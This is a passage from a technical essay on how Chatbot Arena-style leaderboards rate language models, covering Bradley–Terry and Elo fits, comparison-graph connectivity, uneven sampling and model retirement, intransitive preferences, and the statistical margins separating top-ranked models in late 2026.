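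Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's lower F1 score to a "rare events" problem that overrates dominant models, but losses are not rare in their example, GPT-4 Turbo, which has 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit also reproduces each model's total wins in the data it uses, so it can't overstate GPT-4 Turbo's overall win rate there. They also tried a weighted fit, which made almost no difference.

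The F1 score itself is a more likely cause. For each pair, the study rounds the forecast number of wins down and measures its overlap with the actual number, then averages over pairs. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of beating an opponent it meets four times in the held-out votes. The correct forecast is 1.8 wins, which rounds down to one. A system that wrongly rates the two models equal forecasts two wins. The wrong forecast averages an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the correct one. The score therefore favours systems that rate weak models too close to their opponents, as Elo can do with a small K. Bradley–Terry did trail Elo by more among the ten lowest-rated models (0.12 on average) than among the ten highest (0.08).

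Ties may explain part of the difference at the top. In the paper's formulas, Elo counts a tie as half a win, while the Bradley–Terry likelihood includes only wins and losses. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, leaving out the ties gives a forecast of 71 wins in 100, and counting them as half-wins gives 65. Against the 50 outright wins, the F1 scores are 0.83 and 0.87. Bradley–Terry can also go wrong on uneven match-ups if one strength per model is not enough to describe the results, but the study doesn't separate that from the effects of scoring. Its two datasets differ in size, models and prompts as well as evenness. A cleaner test would draw even and uneven samples from the same votes.

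Glicko also does less to hold down the ratings of lucky new models than Daynauth and colleagues suggest. If a new model starts with the same rating as well-measured opponents and wins 64 of 100 battles against them, Bradley–Terry puts it 100 points above them and Glicko, with the usual starting rating deviation, puts it about 99 above. Readers can see that the new rating may be due to luck from the uncertainty reported beside it, and Arena also reports an interval for its Bradley–Terry scores.

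A larger test suggests that the choice between Elo and Glicko matters little for prediction. Tang, Wang and Jin measured the log loss of both systems on 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. Log loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Elo scored 0.6607 and Glicko 0.6602, while giving each model a 50% chance in every battle would score 0.693.

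## How well connected are the graphs behind public arenas?

Elo, Glicko and Bradley–Terry all compute ratings from the same votes, so none of them can make up for comparisons an arena never collected. Whether bottlenecks are a real danger therefore depends on which models public arenas have compared, and how often.

### Chatbot Arena's graph in September 2024

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's dataset held 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 models by September 2024. The votes covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, or 42%. The average model had been compared with 54 others, and the average compared pair had about 400 votes. A fifth of the votes were ties, or about 80 per compared pair. Ford's condition would therefore almost certainly hold if the graph was connected.

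These totals don't prove that the graph was connected. Two isolated groups of 64 and 65 models could contain up to 4,096 compared pairs, more than Chatbot Arena had. Ameli and colleagues assume a connected graph. A split is unlikely, because each new model battles models already on the site.

Many pairs are probably missing because the two models were never on the site at the same time. Even if timing explained every missing pair, so that each model met only those that arrived shortly before or after it, 3,455 compared pairs would be enough for most models to have met about 30 on either side. That is well above √129, or about 11, the point at which the length of the list stops dominating Chen's bound. If the models were equally strong and each pair had 400 votes, the standard error of the rating gap would be about 5 points between the oldest and newest models and about 3 between two neighbours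 in the middle of the sequence. Real votes are spread less evenly, so some gaps will be less precise, but there is no sign of a serious bottleneck in these counts.

A newer public dataset, from 2025, is smaller, with 53 models and 136,000 comparisons according to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be about 99 votes for each of the 1,378 possible pairs, and any rating gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. The review contrasts arena data with the preference data that developers use to train language models. Each comparison in training data is usually between answers to one prompt, so the graph falls into many separate pieces. An arena's graph is much better connected because the arena pools comparisons across prompts.

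Researchers have also measured λ2 on samples of arena votes, though not on the live leaderboard's own graph. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, took the 30 most-compared models in a set of LMArena votes and built two graphs with 1,650 comparisons each, weighting each edge by its number of votes. One graph repeated local match-ups and had a λ2 of 8. The other linked models across the whole list and had a λ2 of 95, out of a maximum of 114 for that many votes. Yang and Ma's bound on the largest rating error is proportional to 1/√λ2, so it is about 3.5 times tighter for the second graph, even though both graphs have the same number of votes.

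### Retirement and uneven sampling

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues studied how Chatbot Arena chose which models to pair, tracking 243 public models on its leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. From 3 March to 23 April 2025, 205 of these averaged ten or fewer battles. The researchers call this silent deprecation. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired.

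By this measure, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models (which anyone can download, often under a restrictive licence) and 89% of fully open-source ones. A proprietary model was nearly twice as likely as an open one to still be collecting votes.

Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, roughly 150 a day, to estimate how often each model appeared. For each developer, they then found the largest share of a day's battles that any one of its models took part in.

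| Developer | Model with the highest share | Battles in that day's sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | gaia (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16% |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

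If 38 models, the number still active in spring 2025, had appeared equally often, each would have been in about 5% of battles. The tenfold difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but it exaggerates the usual difference between developers. The daily samples are small, so GPT-4.5's true share that day could have been from about 25% to 44%, and the Reka model's from about 1% to 8%. Picking the highest share also favours developers with many models, and Google had 25 in the sample while Reka had one.

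Some of the difference comes from age. GPT-4.5 reached its 34% within a day or so of its release, while the year-old Claude 3 Opus never got above 1.7%. Age doesn't explain all of it, because Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B was also new in March and peaked at 3.3%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the arena's whole history, proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and 41 open-source models 8.9%. OpenAI alone received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Each of the roughly 3 million votes compares two models, so these shares come to about 31,000 votes per proprietary model, 21,000 per open-weight model and 13,000 per open-source model. In a well-connected graph, those vote counts would give standard errors of about 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 points. The unequal shares therefore make little difference to the precision of an average model's rating, though averages hide models that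 left early with few votes.

Singh and colleagues were more concerned about training. A developer that serves its own model to the arena sees every prompt the model receives and can use them to tune later models to suit the arena's visitors. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They based their warning about disconnected graphs on the seven-model simulation, not on a measurement of the arena's graph.

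### Arena's reply

Arena disputed several of these claims, including the figure of 8.8% for open models. It put their share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve its visitors' experience. It added that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. It didn't dispute the count of 205 retired models and promised to be clearer about how it retires them.

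The sharpest disagreement was over private testing. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and argued that a developer could test many variants and publish only the luckiest. Arena replied that the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it would fade as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 18 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but their approximate formula overestimates the expected gain, which is about 14 points when calculated exactly. If the variants' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, they put the gain at 56 points. Nearly all of that comes from real differences in quality, which Arena regards as a benefit of testing. The two sides are therefore fairly close on how much luck contributes, but disagree about whether it is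 fair for a developer to use the arena to choose its best variant.

Arena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured certain developers. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March of that year allowing developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels. But Arena's reply promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included that statement by mid-2025. Arena said that all developers had the same access, subject to capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

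Arena's last objection concerned training on arena data. Singh and colleagues had trained three versions of a model with different amounts of arena data, and the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix. Arena pointed out that this test used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't directly show a gain on the live leaderboard. But the prompts come from the arena, and rankings on this test correlate closely with the arena's own.

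### The current rules

Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena's April 2026 policy gave more frequent sampling of new and leading public models as an example of these adjustments, but the newer text no longer includes it.

Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore take part in up to 80% of battles, but never against one another. This restriction helps keep the graph connected, because a batch of private variants can't form a separate component.

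Arena may retire a model if, for example, it is no longer publicly accessible, a newer model in the same series exists, or several developers offer cheaper and strictly better models. Since June 2025 it has publicly listed retirements from battle mode. Singh and colleagues quote an older rule that allowed some retirements after 3,000 votes. A model retired at that point has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, even if its opponents are equally strong and their ratings are known exactly, and it can't collect more votes to reduce that error.

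None of these rules sets a minimum number of votes between new and established models, but roughly uniform sampling provides such votes anyway, as long as some established models stay active.

New models collect votes faster when the arena shows them more often. To collect 10,000 votes, a model that appears in 5% of battles needs 200,000 battles on the site, while one that appears in 34% needs only about 29,000. Yang and Ma also prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, extra votes on favoured models can't weaken their guarantee, even if an adversary chooses the extra pairs after seeing the earlier results. But an arena has a limited number of visitors, so showing some models more often leaves fewer votes for the others. That seems a reasonable trade for a leaderboard whose readers mostly care about the top.

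### A chain of generations

Retiring a model can't disconnect the graph as long as Arena keeps the old votes and new models battle established ones. A retired model's rating can become slightly more precise, because its former opponents continue to receive votes.

The published ratings use nearly the full record, including battles against retired models. They leave out only the votes that Arena's quality filters remove and those it drops in occasional corrections. In July 2026, for example, Arena dropped all votes on Claude Fable 5 cast before 1 July from four of its leaderboards. That can't isolate the model in the comparison graph, because it went on to collect new votes.

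As models come and go, the graph starts to look like a chain of overlapping generations. Models from 2023 were compared with models from 2024, and some of those with models from 2025, but few 2023 models were ever compared with 2025 models. Men's tennis from 1980 to 2024, the example from Han and colleagues' simulations, is an extreme case. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* reports a version of λ2 for 1,103 players, adjusted for how many matches each one played. On this scale, a large round robin scores about 1 and a simulated random graph scored 0.67, but tennis scored only 0.05. The review describes this as a sign of weak links between parts of the graph. A likely cause is that the earliest players retired long before the latest began.

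An arena has far more votes per competitor, which makes its chain much stronger. Suppose the models on Arena's November 2026 list formed ten generations of 43 equally strong models, and each model met everyone in its own generation and in the generations just before and after. If the 9.2 million votes were spread evenly over these pairs, each pair would have about 360. The gap between two models in the newest generation would have a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the gap between a model in the newest generation and one in the oldest. The chain would add very little error because about 666,000 votes would compare models from each pair of neighbouring generations.

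The next table gives the standard error of the gap between two generations' average ratings when fewer votes link them, assuming those votes are spread evenly across the models on both sides.

| Votes joining each pair of neighbouring generations | Neighbouring generations (points) | First and tenth generations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 666,000 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 33 |
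| 100 | 35 | 104 |

Comparisons between the oldest and newest models become unreliable only when very few votes, by the standards of a large arena, link one generation to the next. Even then, comparisons between the current leaders are hardly affected if they belong to the same generation. If almost all votes stayed within generations, the estimated gap between two of the newest models would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. Weak links between generations are therefore a bigger problem for measuring how much AI models have improved since 2023 than for choosing between this month's top two.

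An operator can strengthen a weak chain of comparisons by bringing back a few old models. If each pair of successive generations has 1,000 votes, adding 1,000 votes between the first and tenth generations would cut the standard error of the rating gap between those two from 33 points to about 17, even if the newer models were 400 points stronger. Open-weight models are best for this because anyone with a copy can run them after the developer stops offering them. Yet Singh and colleagues found that Arena had retired a larger share of open-weight models than of proprietary ones.

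These figures cover only chance error. Visitors' prompts also change over the years, which can distort comparisons between model generations, no matter how many votes connect them.

### Where the graph is thinner

New models are most often the weakly connected ones. Arena added 13 models to its text leaderboard in September 2026 alone. It can list a model after 1,000 votes, when the margin of error is still at least about 22 points either way, nearly as large as the 26 points separating first from tenth place in November. The problem usually goes away as the model collects more votes, unless its developer withdraws it first.

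Small categories don't have that remedy because they receive only a fraction of the votes. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses the hardest prompts, which made up 5.5% of the total when the leaderboard launched in November 2025. If that share applied to all the votes on the November 2026 text list, the Expert ranking would have about 508,000 votes for 427 models, or fewer than six per possible pair. Even if those votes were spread evenly across all pairs, the gap between any two models would have a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 2.4 on the full leaderboard.

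Within a category, some pairs of models are also compared more often than others. Arena chooses the two models but the visitor chooses the prompt, so an operator can't easily fill in a missing comparison on, say, legal questions in Korean. When Arena changed how it processed its data in January 2026, it warned that scores could fluctuate more for models and leaderboards with fewer votes. Since July 2025, it has also given rare match-ups more weight, which widens the confidence intervals further. Arena said this would produce more ties where models have few votes, as in its vision arena.

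Language leaderboards use only a small share of an arena's votes and connect older models to newer ones through a chain of generations. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. At the 2023 rate, a model with 5,000 votes would have about 50 in Russian, and its Russian rating would have a standard error of at least 49 points. At the later rate, it would have 785 votes in Russian and a standard error of about 12 points. Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, then fell to 6.2% in January 2025. A language leaderboard can therefore have a period with few comparisons in the middle of its history even when the overall graph has none.

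## Can the schedule change the ranking even with unlimited votes?

More votes would fix a thinly sampled language leaderboard if each model had a single strength that decided all its match-ups. But when no single set of strengths reproduces the true win rates, the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, and the match schedule affects the ratings as well as their precision. Extra votes don't remove this effect on the ratings.

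### Three models in a circle

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The table shows the ratings a Bradley–Terry fit would reach with unlimited votes, in points above or below average.

| Schedule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B and B–C only | +70 | 0 | −70 |
| B–C and C–A only | −70 | +70 | 0 |
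| C–A and A–B only | 0 | −70 | +70 |
| All three pairs, A–B twice as often | +14 | −14 | 0 |

The round robin gives a three-way tie. Each schedule that leaves out one pair is connected and meets Ford's condition, but each puts a different model first. With a million votes split between A–B and B–C, the fit would place A 141 points above C, with a margin of error below 2 points, even though C would win 60% of direct battles against A.

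The last row shows that the schedule can change the ranking even when every pair is compared. According to *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021), if one rock-paper-scissors pairing is more common than the other two, which are equally common, Bradley–Terry ranks the winner of the common pairing first.

Majority preferences can form a circle even if every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no scoring of the options can represent such preferences.

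### Misranking without a circle

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that the problem is more general. Let P_ij be the true chance that i beats j, and q_ij the share of votes that the schedule gives to that pair. With unlimited votes, the ratings r settle where, for every model i,

sum over opponents j of q_ij × (P_ij − predicted chance from r_i − r_j) = 0.

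If the schedule is connected, exactly one set of ratings solves these equations, up to adding the same constant to every rating. But at least two connected schedules give different solutions unless the true log-odds add up along every chain of models.

The proof uses schedules with only one route between any two models. The fitted gap between two models is then the sum of the log-odds along that route. If the log-odds aren't additive, two routes between the same pair of models can have different totals, so a schedule built around one route gives a different gap from a schedule built around the other.

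The log-odds can fail to add up even when the pairwise results fit a single order. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, and the better model wins 60% of the votes in every pair, however far apart the two are. An arena collects unlimited votes, but only on A–D, C–D and B–C. A 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead, so A and C are each rated 70 points above D, and B is rated 70 points above C. The leaderboard therefore puts B first, 70 points ahead of A, although A beats every other model.

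A round robin would have ranked these four correctly. Tang and colleagues prove that with uniform match-ups and unlimited votes, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of average win rates. Since the fit reproduces every model's total wins, a model that wins more against the same field must have the higher strength. With arbitrary match-ups, the order can be wrong even among models whose scores are confidently separated.

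Average win rate isn't always the obvious standard, though. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. B has the highest average win rate in a round robin, but a reader choosing between A and B might prefer the direct result, which favors A.

### An average weighted by the schedule

In the earlier square of four models, the two routes from A to C implied leads of 200 and 141 points, and the fit gave 170. If those win rates were exact and the 200-point route received nine times as many votes as the other, the fit would give 194. When the rating model is wrong, the fitted gap falls between the gaps implied by different routes, and the schedule determines how much weight each route gets.

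LMSYS's 2024 definition of a model's true score includes this dependence. It defines the true score as the one that best predicts votes when the arena draws pairs from a stated distribution. LMSYS chose the uniform distribution, in which every pair is equally likely. Because the real schedule was uneven, LMSYS proposed the inverse weighting described earlier, which gives more weight to votes on pairs the arena was less likely to choose.

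In the circle with twice as many A–B votes, the arena chooses A–B half the time and each other pair a quarter of the time. The weights are then 2, 4 and 4, and the three-way tie returns. The weighting prevents an operator from moving a model up the ranking by showing it more often against opponents it does well against.

Inverse weighting can't make up for missing votes between models that have never met, because there is nothing to weight. In the September 2024 dataset, 58% of the possible pairs had no votes, so weighting couldn't achieve the uniform target for the full list. Weighting also doesn't change the win rates. The reweighted fit predicts an even contest between A and C, although their votes split 60 to 40.

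LMSYS adopted "sandwich" standard errors for its confidence intervals, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The intervals show how far an estimated score may be from the score that unlimited votes would give under the chosen weights, but they don't account for how much that score would change under another reasonable choice of weights.

With uniform weights, the ranking also depends on which models are on the list. Suppose a developer adds an exact copy of C to the circle, and every pair of models meets equally often. B now tends to beat two of its opponents, and A tends to lose to two. B moves to first place, 17 points above C and its copy and 35 above A, although the win rates between A, B and C haven't changed.

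On a long list, the effect is much smaller. If 20 copies of one model joined a list of 427 equally strong models, and a rival won only 40% of its battles against the copies, the rival would lose about 3 points. An operator could reduce this effect by giving each family of models a fixed total weight, but it would have to define the families.

### Evidence of circles in real votes

To test Bradley–Terry on 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles, Tang and colleagues split the votes at random and fitted one half. They checked whether information from that fit improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half, which it shouldn't do if the model is right. Their standard version of the test did not reject the model on the arena votes, but a version with different added information did (p = 0.001). In chess and Go, the standard version rejected it with p-values below one in ten billion.

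A dataset this large can reveal very small departures, so the size of the misfit matters more than the p-value. Tang and colleagues also tried rating systems that can represent circles. One gives each model several numbers instead of one, and another keeps a separate win rate for every pair. Their log losses on arena votes were 0.6611 and 0.6619, slightly worse than Elo's 0.6607. On the card game Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck as the competitors, the same systems clearly beat Elo, with losses of 0.6847 and 0.6853 against 0.6898. These systems can therefore improve on Elo when circles are large, and their failure to do so on arena votes suggests that any circles there are small.

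*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined win rates among selected models in an early Chatbot Arena dataset. GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, but the win rates didn't fit a complete ordering. Chance can easily produce such patterns. If three models are equally good, either model in each pair is equally likely to lead, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A quarter of such trios will therefore appear cyclic, however many votes they have.

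AI judges also contradict themselves when they compare individual answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long-form answers, the rate of circular verdicts was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) guards against some near-ties by counting a preference as a win only above 52.5%. Many circles among single answers may cancel out when an arena averages over thousands of prompts.

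### Related models

One departure from Bradley–Terry has a clear pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* sorted the pairs in 1.8 million arena votes by how closely the two models were related. It then gave each kind of pair a multiplier k:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (strength of i − strength of j).

Unrelated pairs have k = 1. A larger k means that votes are more lopsided than the two scores imply.

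| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which equals a lead of about 105 rating points. Their results against shared opponents implied a 60.3% win rate, or a lead of about 73 points.

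The study's explanation comes from choice theory. Two unrelated models differ in many ways, and voters disagree about which differences matter. Two versions of one model behave similarly in most ways, so the vote depends on the few details that differ, and the better version wins more consistently. Versions of the same model also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. When comparing two versions, voters seem either to see no difference or to agree on which answer is better.

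The pattern held up in checks on prompt topics, launch dates and repeated prompts. The main figures exclude ties, and counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller release of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though none of the three intervals clearly excluded 1 in the main version of that comparison.

A schedule can cause a rating error when direct votes between two models imply a different gap than their results against other models. Suppose a new version is 50 points better than its predecessor, based on results against unrelated models. Direct votes between the two versions would put the lead at about 69 points. If half of the new model's votes were against its predecessor and half against well-measured unrelated models, its fitted lead would be about 59 points.

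Real schedules can change the ranking much less, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Correcting for relatedness moved models by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8. The corrected and uncorrected scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. On the 2025 release, a different correction based on the similarity of the answers moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers. That release has only a thirteenth as many votes, but the result suggests that the schedule affects unusual models more than the first correction implies.

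The study also tested showing near-copies side by side. Four AI judges chose among three answers, one of them from an outsider. When a near-copy of one model replaced an unrelated answer, the odds of choosing the outsider over that model rose by about 11%, so the copy took votes mainly from the model it resembled. Within individual prompts, the effect was smaller and not clearly above zero. An arena that shows two answers at a time avoids this vote-splitting.

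### Changing prompts

If a model is excellent at code and mediocre at conversation, its rating depends on the mix of prompts. When that mix changes over time, the rating depends on when the model's battles took place as well as on its opponents. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models whose abilities differed sharply between two kinds of task. Model B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating model D on Task 1 but only 20% on Task 2. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2.

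In one scenario, all four models took part throughout. In the other, the arena retired D after the first phase, which lowered A and D in the ranking and raised B and C. The matchup between B and D explains part of this change. With equal numbers of both tasks, B would beat D 55% of the time. But once D retires, the record of their battles covers only the period that suited B, and further votes among the other three models can't correct it, however many there are.

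The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but exaggerates its likely size. B's two win rates against D correspond to a 382-point lead and a 241-point deficit. Each of the other models also had only three opponents, including D, whereas the average model in Chatbot Arena's 2024 data had met 54. Singh and colleagues invented the win rates and present one ranking per scenario.

They also treat the ranking without retirement as the true one. That ranking averages over both phases, so it describes the arena's whole history. A reader who wants to know which model is best on today's prompts would need a ranking from the second mix alone, and keeping D active would provide only part of that.

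The gap between real models varies greatly by topic. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, using another model as the judge and 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4's win rate was 96.7% on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. But each topic was a small fraction of the arena's traffic, so a shift in one of them would barely move the overall score.

Larger shifts can matter, such as the growth in Russian prompts from 1% to 15.7% of the total. If a model wins 60% of its Russian battles and 50% of all others, against equally rated opponents, its overall rating is about 10 points higher under the later mix than the earlier one. A model retired before the shift would not get those points. Ten points is small compared with the gains between model generations, but it is more than a third of the gap between first and tenth place in November.

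Bringing old models back for a few thousand battles would test them on current prompts. An operator could also weight old votes so that their mix of topics matches today's. Weighting works only for topics the old votes cover, and only if the operator's categories capture the differences between prompts that affect the ranking.

### Users who want different things

Results can differ between users as well as between prompts, and disagreement among users is enough to make a ranking depend on the schedule. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Votes on every pair of models therefore split 60 to 40, the same pattern that put B ahead of A in the earlier example with four models.

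Haghtalab and colleagues were more interested in a problem that no schedule of single votes can solve. They describe a second population, made up of ten smaller groups, with the same pairwise results as the first. A leaderboard of a, b and c serves this second population well because it includes every user's favourite. In the population with two camps, 40% of users like those three models least. Unlimited votes on all 15 pairs would not distinguish the two populations, because they differ in which votes come from the same person.

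The proposed standard is local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for each excluded model, no more than 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. A top-five list therefore fails if more than 20% of users prefer the same excluded model to all five.

To test Arena's method, the researchers took the 20 highest-rated models from the 2025 vote release and simulated a group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each group's typical ranking was the Bradley–Terry ranking for that category. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry top four and top five both violated the standard. With more variation among users, only the top five did, and with a lot of variation, neither did. The researchers' own ranking methods met the standard in every case.

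This is evidence that a single score can hide the preferences of a sizeable minority, but it probably overstates how coherent the minorities are. Someone who asks about both code and holidays belongs to two categories, while each simulated user has one fixed ranking. The category rankings also come from limited votes, so some of the differences between them must be due to chance.

To build a stable top-k list, the remedy needs roughly k comparisons from each user, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the algorithm chooses them in response to earlier answers. But LMSYS's early 2024 dataset had fewer than three conversations per user. Separate leaderboards for code, languages and other uses address part of the same problem with ordinary votes, as long as the operator knows which divisions matter.

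### When connectivity is no longer enough

Bradley–Terry can infer a missing result because it assumes that log-odds add up. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) examines what remains possible under a weaker assumption, strong stochastic transitivity. This assumption requires a true order in which a higher model does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent, but it doesn't specify how the win rate for one pair follows from the others.

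Under Bradley–Terry, unlimited votes on the pairs linked in any connected graph are enough to determine every win rate, but they may not be under the weaker assumption of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a star schedule, as used in some expert studies, compares each model only with a baseline, and A and B each beat the baseline 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry then implies that A and B are equal. Under strong stochastic transitivity, A could beat B 60% of the time, or B could beat A 60% of the time, and the votes against the baseline would be the same in both cases.

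Pananjady and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let n be the number of models and α the size of the largest set in which no two models have met. For the least favourable win rates, the average squared error of any method's estimated win rates is at least

α(α − 1) / (4n²).

A star is among the best graphs by λ2 but among the worst by this bound. With 427 models, its α is 426 and the bound is 0.248, while guessing 50% for every pair would give an error of at most 0.25. Paths and barbells fail in a similar way. These graphs fail because of how many models or groups have never been compared directly, which λ2 and the effective resistance don't measure.

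The result allows for the worst possible placement of models in the graph. If the operator assigns models to positions at random, Pananjady and colleagues show that many more schedules work. Up to a constant factor, the error is then at most the average of 1/√d over all models, where d is a model's number of different opponents. This bound can be small even when the models form two large groups with no comparisons between them. Each group is a random sample of the full list, so a model's win rate within its group indicates roughly where it stands overall.

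Arenas don't pair models at random. They mostly compare new models with their contemporaries, which are stronger than the models of two years earlier, so a model's win rate within its generation is weak evidence of its place on the full list. An arena that hasn't compared every pair directly therefore has to rely on some version of the Bradley–Terry rule.

The rule works well on average. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* compared the direct log-odds for each pair with those implied by at least three shared opponents. If Bradley–Terry holds, the direct log-odds should rise one for one with the indirect log-odds. Among unrelated models, the slope was 0.99. This suggests that arena votes are far from the theorem's worst case, although individual pairs can still deviate in either direction when the slope is near 1.

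### The size of the remaining misfit

The same study provides a way to estimate those deviations. Its analysis of the 2024 votes covered 2,650 pairs, with an average of about 430 decisive votes each. The variance of the pairs' results around the Bradley–Terry predictions was 1.71 times what chance alone would produce. Scatter of this size would arise if true win rates typically differed from the predictions by about 2 percentage points, or 15 rating points. The ratio in the 2025 release is 1.13, but because that release has fewer votes per pair, this implies nearly the same deviation. Some of the excess may come from people who voted many times, so 15 points is more likely to be too high than too low.

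If these deviations are unrelated from one pair to the next, they largely cancel when a model meets many opponents. In a well-connected graph where two models each have d different opponents, the gap between them then has a lasting error of about

15 × √(2/d) points,

compared with what a full round robin would give.

| Different opponents per model | Lasting error of a gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (star) | 21 |
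| 5 | 9 |
| 54 | 3 |
| 426 (round robin) | 0 |

The last row is zero because the error is measured against the full round robin. The formula slightly overstates the error as d approaches a full round robin. With 54 opponents, the average in the 2024 data, the choice of opponents changes a typical gap by about 3 points. Shared causes, such as a change in prompts that favours one style of model, don't cancel out and can add to the error.

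Repeating the same match-ups narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce this error. Even with unlimited votes, a star schedule would still misstate a typical gap by about 21 points, almost the difference between first and tenth place on the November list.

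## Does a well-connected graph make the top places secure?

Even with an ideal schedule, it takes many votes to separate two models that are almost equally good. A model with a true lead of 5 Elo points wins only about 50.7% of its battles against the other. If the two have met only each other, an observed lead of 5 points becomes significant at the 95% level after about 18,500 votes. In a round robin of 100 equally strong models, where the votes are used to rank all the models at once, the same lead needs about 1.8 million votes to become significant, with each model in about 37,000 of them.

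| Observed lead (points) | Direct votes needed | Votes needed in a round robin of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116,000 | 11.5 million |
| 5 | 18,500 | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 4,600 | 460,000 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 115,000 |

At these sample sizes, the lead equals 1.96 standard errors. Being fairly sure of detecting a true lead takes more votes, because half of all samples will show a smaller lead than the true one. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a 5-point lead takes about 37,900 direct votes. If a third of the votes are ties and ties count as half-wins, the requirement falls by about a third.

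### The leaders' margins in November 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores and margins of error for 16–22 November. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 ± 10 points after 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520 ± 5 after 27,193. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so Carbon's 7-point lead is not significant. Two equally good models would score at least 7 points apart 22% of the time.

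| Leaderboard | Places compared | Gap (points) | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1st and 2nd | 7 | 11 |
| Text | 1st and 4th | 16 | 12 |
| Text | 1st and 10th | 26 | 11 |
| Text | 5th and 10th | 5 | 7 |
| Web development | 1st and 2nd | 5 | 19 |
| Web development | 2nd and 3rd | 47 | 14 |

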